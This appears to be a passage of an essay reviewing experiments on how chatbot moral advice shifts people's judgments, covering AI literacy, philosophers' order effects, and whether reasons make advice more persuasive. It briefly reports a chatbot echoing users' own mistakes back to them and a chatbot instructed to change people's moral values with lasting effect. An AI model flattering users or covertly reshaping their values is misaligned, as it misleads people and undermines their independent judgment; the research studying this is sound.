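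Existing knowledge of chatbots appears to help in a narrower way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people check a chatbot's answers to factual questions however they liked. When the chatbot was wrong, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to answer correctly, but not clearly less likely to agree with the chatbot. Presumably they were better at finding the right answer once they doubted the wrong one. The study only partly supports Ostermaier's suggestion to consult another bot. Consulting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy overall, but when the first chatbot was wrong, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. These results don't show cause and effect, because people chose for themselves whether to check.

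Two other results suggest limits to what literacy can do. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, AI-literate users overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that training in AI literacy and prompting improved the advice people got from a chatbot, but didn't stop their own mistakes from spreading into that advice. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a moral view could similarly have the chatbot repeat that view.

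We can't tell from these studies how much literacy would protect moral judgment. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether people reject bad advice and keep good advice. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, but researchers can still measure how far people's judgments swing with the advice. If a chatbot advises for or against the push more or less at random, its advice should hardly move anyone, whichever answer is right. Researchers could therefore teach one group about chatbots and see whether its swing is smaller than an untaught group's.

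### Whether ethical training helps

Professional philosophers are an obvious group to look to for ethical literacy, and many of them know the trolley problem well. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether their expertise protects philosophers from irrelevant influences. They found that the order of the cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and that it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

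They then tried to make the effect go away. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated the switch case and either a push from a bridge or a version with a trapdoor. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as morally equal when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but there was no sign that expertise made them less sensitive to the order of the cases.

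The researchers also told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no less affected. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed these findings.

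This is discouraging for ethical literacy, since few users will get as much training as an ethics professor. But a philosopher's considered stance usually develops over years of comparing theories and cases, and a rating given within a minute or two may not reveal much of it. The order of the cases also had little effect on ratings of the push from the bridge. On a scale where 7 meant extremely bad, the push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, while the switch averaged 3.2 when first and 4.2 when second. In the 2023 study, advice had moved people more on the push than on the switch, so case order and advice don't seem to depend on the same weakness.

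No one in these experiments gave the philosophers advice, either. The order of two cases can affect a person's judgment without their noticing, whereas a reader can see a recommendation and argue with it. An ethicist who is vulnerable to order effects might still be quite good at resisting advice.

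## Later experiments on whether reasons matter, 2024 to 2026

A replication in Japan failed to reproduce ChatGPT's influence on the bridge dilemma. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, first asked 111 people for their judgment without any advice, a comparison that the 2023 study lacked. Half approved of throwing the switch and 22.5% approved of the push. Another 1,814 people then each read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT or to an expert, for one option in one of four decisions, and made that decision. The advice changed judgments of the switch but had no significant effect on judgments of the push. A small sample doesn't explain this result, because Ikeda's test statistic implies that approval of the push differed by at most about 10 points between readers of opposite advice, compared with 38 and 55 points in the 2023 study.

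Ikeda suspects that logical arguments do little against strong negative feelings, such as those about pushing someone off a bridge, perhaps especially in Japan. Results for the other two decisions were also mixed. Advice could lead people to choose a male surgeon with 20 years' experience over a woman with 30, but advice to choose the woman had little effect, probably because most people already preferred her. An expert's advice could persuade people to take 90,000 yen now instead of 100,000 yen in a year, but ChatGPT's could not.

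People who tend to doubt their own decisions changed their answers more often, which fits Ostermaier's hunch about uncertain users. But Ikeda measured change against what people said they would have answered without advice, and the 2023 study had shown that such statements are unreliable. Ikeda also didn't test advice without reasons, so the study shows that ChatGPT's influence has limits but not whether its reasons matter.

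### Breaking a promise to an uncle

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) directly tested whether reasons matter, using dilemmas that people might bring to a chatbot. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants in the UK marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

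In Study 1, 189 people judged six such dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Judgments were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The influence of the two sources differed by only 2 points, give or take about 11, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Participants did rate the philosopher as more reliable.

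Study 2 tested whether a chatbot loses influence by giving bad advice. After judging one dilemma, 490 people asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with instructions to be either very useful or useless. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and three varieties of potted plants to one person who asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight. People rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful one. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible advice on the first dilemma, and they judged that dilemma again.

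The useless version was just as influential. Opposite recommendations moved people about 24 points apart when they came from the useful chatbot and 29 points apart when they came from the useless one. Given the margin of error, a bad record could have reduced this gap by about 5 points, but hardly more. Earned trust therefore doesn't explain why people followed the chatbot. Either its arguments convinced them or the recommendation alone was enough.

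Study 3 separated these two possibilities. Landes and colleagues gave 663 people only selfish advice, in one of three versions of similar length. The first gave sensible reasons for the selfish option. The second recommended it and then retold the dilemma. The third gave absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

Advice without reasons moved judgments 7 points toward the recommendation. Advice with good reasons moved them further, but not significantly. The two groups together moved 8.4 points on average, so the 220 or so people who read good reasons moved about 10. Good reasons therefore added about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to +7. They may have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. In the follow-up experiment, by contrast, reasoned advice had done slightly worse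 than unreasoned advice.

The absurd reasons backfired, moving judgments 7 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's recommendation unless something about the answer looks wrong. They compare this to glancing over code a chatbot has written and deciding it seems good enough to try. They caution that they hadn't predicted the reversal when they registered the study. The effect is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but we don't know whether more ordinary bad arguments, ones that don't mention sentient laptops, would also backfire.

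The evidence that people deferred to the advice is a little weaker than the evidence that good reasons don't matter much. The reason for the selfish option, an extra $100, is obvious, so people who changed their minds after a recommendation without reasons may have been reconsidering that reason instead of deferring. The retelling also wasn't perfectly neutral, since it described the uncle's offer as "a financial transaction" and the online sale as "a new opportunity". Nobody judged the dilemma twice without advice, so some of the 7 points could come from thinking about it again.

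Still, this design fixes several weaknesses of the follow-up experiment. Each person's first answer served as a baseline, and the texts were equally long, so none was easier to take in because it was shorter. The slider could record changes in how strongly people held an opinion. Landes and colleagues excluded only 25 people, about 4% of the sample, for failing attention checks, so selective exclusions can't have distorted the result much. The narrow choice of texts remains a problem. For Study 2, they picked two dilemmas on which advice had worked in Study 1, so its effects are a poor guide to everyday dilemmas in general.

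The shifts also look much smaller than those in the bridge dilemma, although a slider and a count of approvals measure different things. On the slider, someone can change sides by moving only 10 points, from 5 to −5. It is fairer to compare each effect with the ordinary spread of opinion. The 24-point gap in Study 2 was about three quarters of a standard deviation. If opinions about the push follow a bell curve, the swings in the follow-up experiment correspond to about one and a half standard deviations, twice as large. Some of that difference may come from the exclusions in the follow-up experiment, and some from Landes's participants having already committed themselves to an answer.

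None of these studies checked whether people kept their new opinions. Landes and colleagues expect such effects to fade, because people who haven't engaged with an argument have little to support their new opinion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), by contrast, 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Their judgments shifted, and had shifted further two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot had no effect. The sample is small and the experiment had no version without arguments, but it raises the possibility that reasons matter more for how long a new opinion lasts than for whether people adopt it.

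### Rules and consequences

Like Landes and colleagues, Wolff found that the source of advice mattered little. But unlike the bridge experiments, the dissertation's first study found that the kind of advice mattered. In that study, 1,168 people, mostly students in Germany, received nine dilemmas with advice and a short explanation, while a control group received no advice. Deontological advice, which appeals to moral rules, raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it came from an AI and by 78% when it came from a human expert. Utilitarian advice had practically no effect from either source.

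In the follow-up experiment, by contrast, approval of the push was far higher after utilitarian advice than in any group that had judged without advice. Wolff suggests that arguments may have weakened the utilitarian advice by drawing attention to the harm it recommends. But Wolff's study did not include advice without arguments for comparison, and in the bridge dilemma, arguments reduced support for the advice to push hardly more than they reduced support for the advice against it.

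The choice of dilemmas is another possible explanation. Wolff's set didn't include the bridge dilemma, and two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis were everyday choices, such as whether to take a train or a bus, where it is hard to say which option is deontological. The influence of advice was also small. People followed the AI's advice 55% of the time and the human's 54%. Because the advice was randomly assigned, they would have agreed with it 50% of the time even if they had ignored it.

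In Wolff's second study, 754 people judged everyday conflicts much like the laptop dilemma. Both altruistic and selfish advice influenced their judgments, but altruistic advice had more effect, whereas Landes and colleagues found larger changes after selfish advice. So people don't simply accept respectable advice and resist the rest. In the third study, participants saw an AI and a human give conflicting advice. They relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and favored neither source.

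### A robotic voice in Moscow

The main evidence that reasons do help comes from the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing everyone else give them. They randomly assigned 165 people to a control group or one of three other groups, with about 41 people in each.

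Participants judged 18 dilemmas, nearly all of which set one life against five. One was a version of the bridge dilemma, and in another, an injured man is lying on the hose that supplies oxygen to five people underwater, and moving him would kill him. In one group, each participant joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them had given the same answer. The other two groups heard a recorded robotic voice, controlled by a hidden experimenter, that they believed was an AI. One of these groups heard only its answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave an answer that went against common moral opinion.

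Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as the distance between people's answers and a predicted answer, so a smaller distance meant more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The gap between the two AI groups was 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect by convention. The AI with reasons and the human majority did not differ significantly.

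In interviews, people who had heard only verdicts described the AI as "a soulless machine" or thought it needed more training. Some who had heard reasons thought it knew more about morality than they did. Participants in the AI groups also seem to have meant what they said, since their spoken answers almost never differed from what they wrote privately. In the group with human actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed.

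The measure is unclear in a way that affects the main result. Venerina and colleagues write that they took the predicted answers from the control group, but also that the actors and the voice contradicted the control group. If both statements are right, people whose answers were close to the predicted ones were resisting the voice, and the AI with reasons was the less influential one. The interviews suggest that the authors' interpretation is correct and their description of the measure is wrong. But the authors chose the quotations as illustrations, so the quotations can't settle the matter. The finding deserves attention, but it is less certain than its statistics suggest.

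### Choosing an advisor

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked which advisor people would want to consult. They used a questionnaire about values to work out which side each of 121 people in the US and the UK should favor in eight everyday dilemmas. Someone who puts kindness above achievement, for example, should prefer going to a friend's birthday party to spending the evening preparing for work. Participants then compared three AI advisors.

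| Advisor's decision | Advisor's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The one the person's values favor | Based on the person's values | 31% |
| The one the person's values favor | Based on the competing value | 29% |
| The opposite one | Based on the person's values | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people looking for advice prefer an advisor who shares their reasons but not their decision. They suggest that people may welcome an alternative if it starts from what they care about.

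A simpler explanation is that two of the three advisors recommended the same decision, so people who wanted that decision split their choices between them, while people who wanted the opposite had only one advisor to choose. If participants ignored the reasons and 60% of their choices went to the decision their values supposedly favored, the shares would be about 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly what happened. A 40% share for the opposite decision is plausible because the researchers inferred people's preferred decisions from the questionnaire instead of asking for them.

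Comparing the first two rows of the table is the better test, since only the reasons differ. The rows are 2 points apart, with an interval from about −4 to +7. A fourth advisor, with the opposite decision and the competing value, would have allowed a second such test.

Participants no longer preferred the third advisor when they later chose advisors for new tasks without seeing the advice first. They declined help altogether in 12% of choices when the advisor would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them. So despite its title, the study offers little evidence that people care about an advisor's reasons. It also didn't test advice without reasons or measure whether anyone's moral judgment changed.

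### Why the results differ

That leaves the Moscow experiment as the main exception.

| Experiment | People compared | Situation | Effect of adding reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues, May 2023 | 1,269 | Bridge dilemma, read online | None detected |
| Landes and colleagues, Study 3 | About 440 | Everyday dilemmas, online chatbot | About 3 points, not significant |
| Venerina and colleagues | About 83 | 18 mostly life-and-death dilemmas, spoken answers | Large increase |

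Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the Moscow and Landes results. Even the low end of the Moscow estimate, about a third of a standard deviation, is slightly above the largest benefit reasonably compatible with Landes's data. Small samples do produce erratic estimates, and large effects from small studies often shrink when others repeat them. But unless the unclear measure accounts for the difference, something about the situation in Moscow probably made reasons more useful.

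The social setting was different. Participants in Moscow answered aloud, after hearing a voice and while being observed, whereas the others read a text alone. A voice that gives reasons may seem more like a person whose opinion counts. Embarrassment at disagreeing is a less likely explanation, because people in the AI groups rarely wrote down a different answer from the one they had said aloud.

The dilemmas may also matter. Most people can see both sides of the bridge or laptop dilemma without help, but it takes some effort to work out who dies when a hospital machine pumps a toxic chemical out of five patients and into a sixth. After a dozen scenarios like that, participants might welcome a sentence explaining the answer.

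People's prior opinions may best explain why the results differ. In the bridge dilemma, either verdict is respectable, so a recommendation without reasons raises no suspicion. In the Moscow study, the AI gave answers that, by design, most people reject. Without an explanation, such an answer looks like a malfunction, and some interviewees took it as one. This would fit the idea that people defer unless something looks wrong, and that reasons mainly reassure them about a strange verdict. But this idea can't explain all the results, because most people in Japan also rejected the push, and Ikeda's arguments for it didn't persuade them.

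Researchers could test this by giving people popular and unpopular verdicts on the same dilemmas, with and without reasons, in texts of equal length. If reasons mainly reassure people, they should help the unpopular verdicts but make little difference to the popular ones.
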